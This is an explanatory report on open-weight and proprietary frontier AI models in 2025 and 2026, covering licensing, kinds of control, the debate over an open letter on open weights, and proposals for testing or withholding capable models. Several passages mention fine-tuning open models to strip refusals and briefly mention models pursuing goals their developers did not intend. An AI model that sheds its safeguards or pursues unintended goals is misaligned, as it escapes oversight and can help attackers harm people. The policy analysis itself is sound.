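# Open-weight and proprietary frontier AI models in 2025: adoption, capability and control

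## What open-weight and proprietary mean, and who controls what

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Which token comes next depends on the model's weights, billions of numbers set during training. Open-weight models, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, have weights that anyone can download, run and modify. Proprietary models, also called closed models, have private weights, and customers can use the models only through a service run by the developer or a partner company. Anthropic's Claude models are an example. Most arguments about open-weight and proprietary models follow from who holds a copy of the weights.

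### How developers make a model and customers use it

*K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) documents the stages of training for a family of six models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. In pre-training, which takes most of the computing power, the largest model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific writing. Its only task was to predict the next token, and the training software adjusted its weights to improve the predictions. Mid-training followed, with about 1.9 trillion more carefully chosen tokens. In post-training, the model attempted tasks such as searching or using software tools, a checking program scored the results, and the training software adjusted the weights to favour what had worked. The finished weights are 379 billion numbers, stored in 758 gigabytes of files.

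Anyone who has such files, the code that goes with them and enough memory can run the model without the training data. Memory is the usual obstacle. Many large models are now "mixtures of experts", in which each token passes through only part of the network. For instance, gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion weights and uses 5.1 billion of them for any one token, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025). This saves computation, but all the weights still have to be in memory, so a model that is free to download still costs money to run.

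Most customers never handle weights. Their software sends text through an API, an interface to a model on someone else's machines, and they pay by the token. Developers sell access to open-weight models this way too. DeepSeek (2025) opened an API for its R1 model on the day it published the weights, at $2.19 per million tokens of output. But once the weights are out, other companies, known as hosts, can run the same files and sell access at their own prices. Before gpt-oss came out, OpenAI had lined up the Amazon and Microsoft clouds and smaller firms such as Fireworks and Together AI to offer it. It had also signed up OpenRouter, a router that passes each request to one of many models.

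Holding the weights also lets people change them. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model to alter its behaviour. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its own contracts, and an attacker might fine-tune the same model to stop refusing requests. Distillation is the training of one model on the outputs of another. For example, Meta trained its Maverick model partly on the outputs of Behemoth, a much larger model that it had not released, according to *The Llama 4 herd* (2025). Distillation can work from outputs alone, so a rival can distil a model whose weights are private by collecting its answers through an API. DeepSeek's terms for R1 expressly allow distillation. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, proposes that the closed American labs sell the right to distil their models.

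### Open weights and open source

DeepSeek called R1 "fully open-source", and many other companies use the phrase for any model with downloadable weights. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which has maintained the standard definition of open-source software since 1998, has a stricter definition for AI. Version 1.0 requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. To make this possible, the developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and "data information", which means enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

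The definition's data rule is contested. Some critics want developers to release all training data, because nobody can fully reproduce or audit a model without it. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* says this would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. Privacy and copyright law often let developers train on data they may not share, such as medical records, so the definition lets them withhold such data if they describe it in detail. When volunteers tested the definition on existing models, Pythia and OLMo passed, while Llama 2 and Mixtral failed. OSI does not certify models, so these results are only illustrative.

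OLMo 2 is an open-source model. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) accompanied the release of all its training code, datasets, intermediate versions and logs. gpt-oss-120b is only open-weight. It has a standard open-source licence, Apache 2.0, but OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the training data in a few lines, as trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge, which is too little for anyone to rebuild the model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is proprietary, so outsiders cannot download its weights.

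Full openness is rare near the top. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the data recipe OSI asks for. The cost in quality need not be large, at least for mid-sized models: on mathematics and code, *Olmo 3* (2025) puts its 32-billion-parameter base model within a few points of strong open-weight ones. ("Parameters" is the technical word for weights and a model's other learned numbers.)

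What users can do with a model also depends on its licence. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) separates permissive licences, which let people use, change and resell a model freely, from custom licences, which attach conditions. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, requires companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million. Meta's terms for Llama 4 require displaying the words "Built with Llama". Courts have tested very few of these terms.

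### Four kinds of control

People in this debate use "control" for at least four different things, and a release that adds to one can take away from another.

A developer that runs its own model can filter requests, watch for abuse, ban accounts or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it can do none of this to copies that others run. OpenAI acknowledged in the gpt-oss model card that attackers could fine-tune the models to get around refusals, and that it would then be unable to add protections or revoke access. The developer can then rely only on its licence and on safeguards it built in before release, such as filtering the training data or training the model to refuse, though users can often remove the refusals.

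Customers gain from this, because nobody outside can switch off, reprice or alter a copy on their own servers, and the text it processes need not leave the building. Customers of a proprietary service depend on the seller for all of this. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of whether models could recognise prime numbers, on which scores shifted by as much as 60% when OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023. Customers can no longer get either the March or the June version of GPT-3.5. Open weights do not make customers fully independent, however, because anyone who builds on them without the data and code inherits the original developer's choices, as the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* points out.

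A government can require tests of a proprietary model, demand records from the company that controls it, or order that company to cut off a user, provided the company falls under its law. Once a model's weights are public, the government can still regulate hosts and punish misuse, but no one can recall the copies. A rule aimed at the developer can therefore keep a model out of circulation only if it applies before release. Governments are also customers, and a ministry that rents a foreign model may well value public weights because no foreign company could cut off its access to them.

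The public's ability to inspect a model is the kind of control that gets the least attention. Someone studying a closed model sees only the text that goes in and the text that comes out. Michaelov and colleagues explain that the system may also include hidden instructions, filters, web searches and more than one model, so an outsider cannot tell which part produced a given behaviour. Testing can therefore show that the system as a whole can do a task, but not how it does it. With the weights, a researcher can run a fixed version, read the probability the model gives to every possible next token, and examine its internal workings. The weights do not reveal the training data, however. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) notes that even developers of "open" models often keep this data to themselves.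 Without it, outsiders cannot easily check whether a model did well on a test because it had already seen the answers.

Baltes and colleagues also report that, of 18 software-engineering papers that used OpenAI's models and shared their materials, only five had materials complete enough to run, and none of those five fully reproduced the original results. Closed models do not explain all of these failures, since the other 13 papers lacked usable materials.

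| Kind of control | Proprietary | Open-weight | Open-source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer over use | Keeps it | Loses it at release, apart from licence terms | Loses it at release, and may not restrict purposes by licence |
| Customer over its system and data | Only what the contract and settings allow | Full on its own servers, partial through a host | The same, plus the means to retrain |
| State over developers and users | Can act through one company at any time | Can act on the developer before release, then on hosts and users | As for open-weight |
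| Public inspection | Outputs only | Weights and a fixed version | Weights, training code and data information |

### A hospital's choice

Suppose a hospital wants a model to draft discharge letters from patients' notes. If it used a proprietary developer's API, it would get the strongest models available, along with the developer's filters and monitoring. It would have to send the notes to computers run by the developer or a cloud partner, and the contract would determine how they are stored. The developer would also decide when the model changes, which matters if the hospital has spent months checking that the current model's letters are accurate.

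If the hospital uses a hosted open-weight model, the notes still leave its premises, so it again relies on a contract for privacy. But if the host raises its prices or closes, the hospital can switch to another that runs the same weights, and it can keep its own copy of them. It would have more safety work to do, since OpenAI warns that businesses may need extra safeguards to match the protections built into OpenAI's own services.

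The notes would stay inside the hospital only if it ran the model on its own servers. Hardware need not be an obstacle, since gpt-oss-120b fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor and the smaller gpt-oss-20b needs just 16 gigabytes of memory. (The largest K2-Horizon model, uncompressed, would need ten of those processors to hold its weights.) On HealthBench, a test built from realistic health conversations, the larger gpt-oss model scored 57.6 at its highest effort setting, close to OpenAI's proprietary o3, and the smaller one scored 42.5. On the hard subset they scored 30.0 and 10.8, so the smaller model falls further behind on difficult cases. OpenAI says that neither is a substitute for a medical professional. Answering health questions is also a different task from writing letters, so the hospital would have to test the models on its own notes.

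The hospital could then fine-tune the model on past letters. It could also use token probabilities as a rough measure of the model's confidence, which Michaelov and colleagues say a fully closed model does not offer. But someone has to maintain and secure the machines. A large hospital with a capable IT department might reasonably choose its own servers for this task, since drafting letters probably does not require the best model. A small clinic might do better with an API. Public weights give the hospital the option of keeping its notes private but do not guarantee that privacy.

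### The releases of 2025 and the position in December 2026

Five open-weight releases shaped the year, three of them from Chinese companies.

- 20 January: DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem in text before it answers. The company reported results on par with OpenAI's proprietary o1 and chose the permissive MIT licence. It also released six smaller models that it had distilled from R1.
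- 5 April: Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, with 109 billion and 400 billion parameters. Behemoth, their teacher, was still in training.
- 29 April: Alibaba (2025) released Qwen3, eight models of between 0.6 billion and 235 billion parameters. Willison (2025), in *Qwen 3 offers a case study in how to effectively release a model*, expected the two smallest to run on an iPhone and the 32-billion one to fit on a 64-gigabyte Mac.
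- July: Moonshot released Kimi K2. The model has about one trillion parameters, a design that its successor K2.5 kept, according to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence*.
- 5 August: OpenAI released gpt-oss in two sizes, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2.

In December 2026, proprietary models still led by a small margin. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared them on 3 December using the Progress Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest, at 368. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337, a score that a proprietary model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Raschka counts only publicly released models, and the labs may have reached these scores sooner in private. The politics are less settled.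 According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open weights during the summer of 2026 and decided against one, and a major American lab resumed publishing them.

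## The case for open release

The fullest public statement of the case for open release is *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against restrictions that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted on 24 July 2026. Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, and the Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models, according to Forlini's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026).

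### Who signed, and what they want

The letter's first 25 signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, the French developer Mistral, the Linux Foundation, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Hugging Face, which runs the main site for downloading open models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft with shepherding the letter. Google and OpenAI joined over the first weekend, which left Anthropic as the only frontier lab to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Amazon and SpaceX signed later, and by 3 August Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories.

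The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", including the developer's loss of control and modified copies that are hard to trace or reverse, but they argue that prohibition is the wrong response. They ask policymakers to widen access to computing power for startups and researchers, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also defend distillation as a normal technique, and want narrower laws and contracts to deal with unlawful copying from closed models. The White House adviser Michael Kratsios had already accused Moonshot of distilling an American model to build Kimi K3, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*.

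The letter does not specify how capable a model must be before restricting it is no longer premature. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", but that standard is difficult to apply to open-weight models because the harms may be demonstrated only after release, when nobody can recall the model.

Many of the signatories stand to make money from open weights. Forlini points out that Nvidia sells the chips that run these models, and that open models could bring it new customers as OpenAI and Anthropic try to depend on it less. Replit builds its products on other companies' models and can get open ones more cheaply. Fireworks AI and Together AI, which signed later, host open models. Google and OpenAI have less to gain because they depend mainly on closed models, though Forlini suggests that OpenAI may fear a government that decides which models companies can offer.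 Anthropic has a commercial interest on the other side. These interests don't make the premises false, but they are a reason to look for evidence from people with less at stake.

### The six premises

The case has six main premises, and most of them mix a claim that evidence could settle with a judgement about what matters.

| Premise | Claim of fact to test | Judgement of value |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights spread access | They lower the cost of building with AI and bring in new users | How much wider access is worth if it also adds risk |
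| They create competition | They push prices down and let new firms in | Whether power over AI should be spread out for its own sake |
| They free customers from a single supplier | Customers can switch hosts and keep their data in practice | How much quality or convenience to give up for independence |
| They help defenders keep up with attackers | Defenders gain more than attackers from the same release | How much weight to give to rare but very large harms |
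| They let outsiders find faults | Outsiders find faults that developers missed, and fixes reach users | Very little |
| They avoid single points of failure | A wider choice of models makes failures smaller or rarer | Whether many small failures are better than a few large ones |

On access, the signatories say that a startup or university can build on an advanced model without training one or paying frontier prices for every task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* broadly agrees, and adds that without open weights, communities in low-resource regions risk being excluded from AI's benefits. But it says the benefits may outweigh the additional risk for models "not capable enough to be dangerous", depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open weights, jointly produced the *Frontier Open-Weight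 AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which cites this judgement without limiting it to such models. The omission matters because the framework is about frontier models, and whether those are dangerous is the point in dispute.

The argument that open release increases competition applies to clouds, chips and applications as well as model developers. There is some evidence for it. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) describes a marketplace in which the balance between open and closed models shifts with their relative price and capabilities. This suggests that customers treat the two as substitutes, but it does not show how far prices fell as a result. Competition to train the largest models may also remain limited, since training them takes a data centre whether or not anyone publishes the weights.

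Some supporters of open release consider prices secondary. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, compares AI to railroads, oil and electricity, which changed who held power in society. Konwinski, a co-founder of Perplexity, one of the first signatories, argues that who holds this power matters as much as misuse. Someone could accept every forecast of misuse and still agree, so better data would not settle this part of the disagreement.

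The third premise is that customers should own what they build and, like the hospital choosing between hosts, should not be tied to one supplier. The signatories could cite a recent example of such dependence, as American export controls had forced Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks that summer.

The defence argument is that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models to detect and simulate attacks. Tse and colleagues add that defenders can run open-weight models on their own machines when responding to an incident, without depending on a few closed providers. This reasoning is strongest when attackers would have the capability anyway. If the release gives it to them, the benefit to defenders has to outweigh a new threat. In *Model Panic*, a defence of open models, the R Street Institute, a think tank, asks whether restricting one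 provider controls a capability or only who can use it easily. In *Our position on open-weights models* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts the letter's claims about access, competition and customer control but disputes those about defenders and safeguards.

Outside scrutiny is probably the best supported of the six premises, at least for finding faults. With access to the weights, auditors can check a developer's claims against the model's behaviour, and testers can attack the model with the tools a real attacker would use.

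The last premise is that concentrating use in a few closed models creates large targets, which can be breached or can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. But open weights do not automatically spread use across many models. The Open Source Initiative reports that about 200 models account for nearly half of all downloads from Hugging Face, and Tse and colleagues warn that a flaw in a popular model can spread to everything built on it. Customers with copies on their own machines could keep using them if the developer went bankrupt, but they would have much less protection against a flaw that all the copies share.

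### What users of local models say

The letter mostly represents the views of companies. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied individual users on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run open models on their own hardware. They collected 52,518 posts from March 2023 to January 2025, used software to sort them by topic, and closely analysed 134 posts and 2,270 comments.

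Reliability was one of the main attractions. One member complained that unannounced changes to an API had broken their workflow. Another used a model in therapy and needed to keep patients' information private. Low running costs also encouraged experiments. One member calculated that processing 8 billion tokens at home cost $20 in electricity, excluding hardware, against $400 through the cheapest API. Another member estimated that an Apple computer would have to run at full capacity for six years before it became cheaper than using OpenAI's models.

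Members also wanted models without imposed filters, for uses such as horror stories and erotic role-play. One compared a filtered model to a dull knife. The letter's signatories do not use this argument, perhaps because the freedom to remove refusals also worries their opponents. The forum's members saw little danger in that freedom. They thought bad actors would exist whatever the rules, and that a ban would push downloads from trusted sites to less secure channels.

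These members are enthusiasts, and the sample ends just after R1 came out, so the study does not show how common such views are among users in general. It does show that the benefits in the letter matter to people who do not sell models or chips. Members also described drawbacks, including difficult installation and weaker performance in many languages.

### The comparison with open-source software

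The signatories write that in the 1980s, the prevailing belief was that software would advance only if companies kept tight control of their code. Open-source developers shared theirs instead, and their software now supports most of the internet. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) makes the security part of the comparison more explicit in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, quoting the maxim that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", which it credits to Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux. In software, someone reads the code, finds the faulty line, rewrites it and sends the correction to the maintainers, who can then publish it for everyone.

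A model's published weights are billions of numbers, so bad medical advice cannot be traced to a faulty line as a bug in source code can. Correcting it usually means more training, which can disturb the model's other behaviour. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. Even the Open Source Initiative argues that users who have the weights but not the training data and code may be unable to fully audit, improve or secure a model.

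Tse and colleagues also note that a corrected open model helps only the people who choose to adopt it, whereas a proprietary provider can update its model for all users at once. This is a drawback of openness, but open-source software has the same one, so it does not weaken the analogy.

Supporters reply that people can find faults by experimenting on the weights, without reading them. Lee and colleagues cite researchers who used open models to discover weaknesses in safeguards and to develop fine-tuning methods that improve safety. Volunteers also build on one another's work. When the maker of WizardVicunaLM lacked the computing power to train larger versions, other forum members trained versions of up to 30 billion parameters and shared them. Some members added that the missing training materials hardly matter in practice, since few people could afford to retrain a large model.

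This reply is convincing about finding faults but less so about repairing them. Producing new models, as the WizardVicunaLM volunteers did, is different from correcting a known fault in a model that thousands of people already use. The software precedent therefore supports the letter's claims about access and shared innovation better than its claim that openness may make AI more secure.

### Sacks against approval before release

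David Sacks opposes any requirement that the government approve a model before release. Sacks, an investor, was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026 and now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers. His argument applies to closed models too, but it matters more for open weights because nobody can recall them once they are released.

Sacks argues that America won the internet through "permissionless innovation", according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). He predicts that an approval agency would make American models wait in a queue while Chinese developers ignored the rules and caught up. He also expects regulatory capture, with large companies shaping rules that only they could easily meet. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, reports Sacks's view that Amodei thinks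 frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, whereas "we believe it is too powerful to centralize". That is a judgement about power, much like Konwinski's, but the prediction about China is a factual claim that would be hard to test without trying the policy.

Sacks cited Kimi K3 as evidence because it had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding. The result shows that a Chinese lab could compete near the frontier, but not that American controls caused this, because the government had begun holding back models only in June, a few weeks before K3 came out. Kahn also objects that regulated industries can stay competitive, giving the example of San Francisco, which has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. He adds that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content.

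Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rely on market pressure and product liability, under which companies pay for damage their products cause, instead of approval. Liability should give a company that sells access to a model a reason to be careful. It suits open weights less well, because an injured person needs someone to sue, and the letter's signatories admit that modified copies are hard to trace.

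### A defence from outside the industry

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) defends open weights from the perspective of countries that cannot train their own frontier models. Gomes advises the government of Brazil's Federal District and teaches at its school of government. His main claim is that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative moves risk elsewhere. Some users would turn to unofficial channels or to providers outside Western regulation, and others would depend more on foreign clouds. In each case, regulators would see less of what users were doing.

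Dependence is a realistic worry for many governments. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the graphics processors that AI needs. The evidence that restrictions displace risk is more indirect. It includes a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million of Nvidia chips despite export controls, and a Gartner survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Both show people evading restrictions, but neither involved restrictions on weights. Weights are easier to copy than chips, which probably strengthens the argument for models already in circulation, but the argument has less force for unreleased models.

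Gomes also wants much more control than the letter's signatories ask for. The paper proposes chips that can verify what is running on them, safety tests before release, and an international body with a role like the International Atomic Energy Agency's. Gomes acknowledges problems with verification at scale, civil liberties and older chips that lack these features. Anyone could still download a model under this plan, but the hardware would limit what they could do with it.

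## The case for testing or withholding the most capable models

Critics of unrestricted release mostly accept that open weights are good for ordinary models. In Anthropic's statement of 27 July 2026, published three days after the open letter, Dario Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". The dispute is over models that could help someone bring down a power grid or engineer a virus. Some critics want mandatory tests before such models are released, and others want developers to keep the weights private. A third group expects the capability to spread regardless and wants to use the time before then to build defences.

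### The premises they share

The arguments for testing or withholding the most capable models all start from the fact that nobody can undo a release. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) was early in describing the consequences. Even if the developer publishes a corrected version, an attacker who depends on a flaw has good reason to keep the old one, and the developer cannot see what people do with their copies.

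Besides removing refusals, users can fine-tune a model to add dangerous skills it lacked at release, so a model that behaves safely in the developer's tests may not stay safe. For this reason, Seger and colleagues want risk assessments to cover what an attacker could turn the model into.

They accept that openness in ordinary software helps defenders more than attackers, but they expect the reverse for highly capable models, because finding a model's weaknesses takes a lot of time and money and fixing them is difficult. Amodei worries most about biology, because a capable model might help someone quickly make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case.

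In 2023, Seger and colleagues thought that AI was arguably not yet capable enough for the most extreme harms. That judgement now looks out of date, at least for cyberattacks. In 2026 Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Defenders can use such a model to find and fix flaws, but they have to do so before attackers exploit them.

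The remaining premise is that dangerous capabilities reach open-weight models within months of appearing in proprietary ones. Raschka's comparison put the general gap at about three months. Such a short gap makes the danger more urgent but limits what withholding can achieve, since keeping one model private delays attackers only until someone else publishes an equivalent. Much of the disagreement is about how useful a delay of that length would be.

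### Amodei's case for mandatory tests

Amodei mainly fears that authoritarian governments, above all China's, will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for lasting military superiority or repression. Open weights have little to do with this, because the most dangerous model, Amodei writes, may be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army and security ministry. Amodei's secondary concerns are misuse by attackers and alignment problems, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Open weights can raise these risks, whichever country they come from.

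Amodei rejects the proposed ban on American businesses using Chinese open-weight models, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses and could still download the same files. A ban would protect American AI companies from competition without reducing the threat.

Amodei proposes three measures instead. First, the United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and crack down on smuggling. Performance depends heavily on computing power, and China can make few advanced chips itself, so he argues that its developers cannot overtake American ones without American chips. Second, governments should deter "industrial-scale" distillation, which lets Chinese developers build much better models than their chips would otherwise allow. Third, all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should go through mandatory tests for cyber, biological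 and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt.

Only the tests deal directly with open weights. Amodei wants to use them to determine whether a given open model is more dangerous. He also mentions research by AE Studio and Anthropic on modular training, which might make open models safer.

The proposed tests would probably be harder for open models to pass than for closed ones, although the proposal sounds neutral between them. Anthropic (2026) had published a detailed version in June, the *Advanced AI Framework*. Under one of its options, a government agency could act if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe from a developer's models "as deployed", even after allowing for active safeguards. A company that runs its own model can point to its filters, monitoring and account bans, but one that publishes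 the weights cannot, so a closed model might pass where an equally capable open one would fail. If the shared premises are right, that result would reflect a real difference in risk. Mandatory testing could still work as a ban on publishing the strongest models' weights, even though Amodei opposes a ban on open weights as a category.

The framework's remedies also suit proprietary models better. They include fines, a halt to the developer's further deployments and, in extreme cases, an order to restrict access to a model already in use. Such an order would not affect copies already downloaded. Open-weight models therefore have to be tested before release, as Amodei's July statement says they should be, and someone must have the power to stop the release if a model fails.

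### Anthropic's commercial interest

Anthropic sells access to closed models, and all of this would burden its competitors. The Next Web considers Amodei's position coherent but "extremely convenient". It also notes that Anthropic has the most direct grievance, because the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's model Fable. Axios reported that critics also see Anthropic as poorly placed to complain about copying, because it paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit over pirated books.

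In August, Amodei replied to the charge of regulatory capture in a post on X. Kahn reported him as saying that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies while giving smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to cutting-edge models. Amodei conceded that AI tends to concentrate power, but blamed the cost of computing, not regulation. In *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, Ma (2026) reports the further argument that open weights merely shift power to whoever has the most chips.

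The exemptions address the complaint about startups well, but they are less effective against the complaint about open weights, because the open models that compete with Claude are the ones capable enough to need testing.

Some evidence suggests that Anthropic isn't simply protecting its sales. It endorsed a Massachusetts bill that would have required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that failed to comply. Anthropic would have had to follow those rules too. OpenAI later endorsed a version without those provisions, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Amodei also rejected a ban that might have sent some American users of Chinese models to Claude. Seger and colleagues, most of whom worked at universities and research institutes, had called for government oversight of open models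 three years earlier. Anthropic's motives are probably mixed, so someone else should write the tests, but that is a poor reason to go without them.

### Keeping weights private above a threshold

Seger and colleagues went further than testing and concluded that some highly capable models would be too risky to publish, "at least initially". They looked for other ways to get the benefits of openness. A developer could release a model in stages, or give researchers and auditors deeper access than ordinary customers without giving them the weights. It might be able to publish the weights safely later, once society had become more resilient. They doubted that every developer would hold back voluntarily, so they wanted governments ready to use licences, liability and fines.

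In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued for keeping dangerous AI models out of the wrong hands indefinitely. Toner disagrees with this approach in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, but treats their paper as an unusually clear statement of a common view and summarises the reasoning as follows. Advanced AI could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release new bioweapons, and enough people would want to do so that someone will try. Society cannot reliably stop every attempt, and one success could kill thousands or even millions of people. On this view, the only way to manage the risk is to restrict access indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, securing the weights of models that could be catastrophically misused, and building in safeguards that make models less likely to help with an attack. The plan is aimed at terrorists and other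 malicious actors, and Hendrycks and colleagues deal with rival great powers separately.

Withholding a model's weights is appealing when the worst outcome is this bad. Legitimate users could not modify the model or run it themselves, but most could still use it through an API. It is much harder to say how long developers could keep the weights from attackers.

### Theft and releases from abroad

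A developer that withholds its weights still has to protect them from theft. Anthropic's framework would require large developers to defend weights against outsiders and their own staff, hire people to try to break in, and report the findings to the government. These measures reduce the risk of theft but cannot eliminate it.

Theft and publication have different effects, though. A thief gets one copy, and a government that steals a model for its armed forces has good reason to keep it to itself. So theft probably harms the goal of staying ahead of China more than that of keeping dangerous models from terrorists. But a criminal gang might sell the files or post them online, with much the same result as an open release.

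Releases from other countries are the more serious problem, because they can happen without a crime or a lapse by the developer that held back. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, whereas the core techniques for building AI are well known and other states can match frontier models within months. An American lab can withhold its own model but cannot control whether the next Kimi is released. According to Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026), China's president, Xi Jinping, signalled continued support for open-source AI in July, the month Kimi K3 came out.

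Amodei answers that testing would have to be global, with the Chinese Communist Party's cooperation. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons may be possible because it would be in China's interest too. US and Chinese experts explored a similar question in the Brookings Institution's *AI risks from non-state actors*, which grew out of Brookings' dialogue with Tsinghua University, running since 2019. The talks are unofficial, so they show interest in the idea but no commitment from either government.

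Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has a more modest proposal, under which frontier models from any country, open or closed, would eventually have to pass safety tests before being deployed in the United States, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Amodei's objection to a ban applies here too, because American businesses would have to follow the rule but an attacker could ignore it and download the model from somewhere else. The rule would help only if foreign developers valued American customers enough to test their models before publishing them anywhere.

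The remaining option is chip controls, which limit what foreign developers can train. Kapoor and Narayanan accept them as a modest intervention, but say they are far less effective at keeping dangerous capabilities from becoming widely available.

### Who would set the threshold

Anthropic's framework is the most specific about which developers to regulate. Its rules would cover those that train models with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. An agency would review these criteria at least annually. To prevent overreach, the law could require the agency to go to court for any penalty, or let it act only on a fixed list of violations.

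The computing threshold is easy to check, but it may miss capable models. Pre-training takes roughly six operations per token for each weight in use. A mixture-of-experts model that used 30 billion weights at a time and trained on 15 trillion tokens would therefore need about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations, around a quarter of the limit. A company that built only models of this size would be exempt however dangerous they were, and distillation could make them more capable than the computing power used to train them suggests. Anthropic acknowledges that the computing power needed for a dangerous model may fall, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make more sense, but it does not say where that threshold should be.

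Hassabis would let a new standards body decide where to draw the line. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that it would be modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that oversees American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Independent experts would hold a majority on the board, alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community. At first, labs would voluntarily share their models up to 30 days before release. The body would define "frontier" by benchmarks, which it would update as models improved. Amodei supports such a body, Ma reports, and by mid-July the White House was reviewing a proposal based on FINRA.

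Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that any such limit would last. As open models caught up, a government serious about withholding would have to restrict more of them, then API access to capable models, and perhaps the movement of researchers between countries. They ask supporters of withholding to say in advance where they would stop. They also note that the US government once put export controls on encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

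The limits that Anthropic's framework places on the agency partly answer this objection. They would make it harder for officials to punish a company they disliked or to invent new offences, but they would not stop the number of covered models from growing, which depends on how quickly training gets cheaper.

### Using the delay to build defences

Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, explains the problem by distinguishing two policy targets. One is the frontier, meaning the best models at any given time. Building these takes enormous computing clusters, so governments can keep track of who is doing it. The other is a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice make smallpox in a garage. The first model to have it may be extremely expensive, but the cost of matching that model then falls fast. Often, after only a couple of years, a high-end gaming chip can run a task that once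 needed a world-class cluster.

Misuse depends on a model's absolute capabilities, so a model that can help make smallpox is no less dangerous once better models exist. A threshold that rises with the frontier will eventually exempt that model, while a fixed threshold will cover more and more people. Toner imagines a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil naturally contains traces of uranium. Toner thinks indefinite withholding would become steadily more invasive and less effective.

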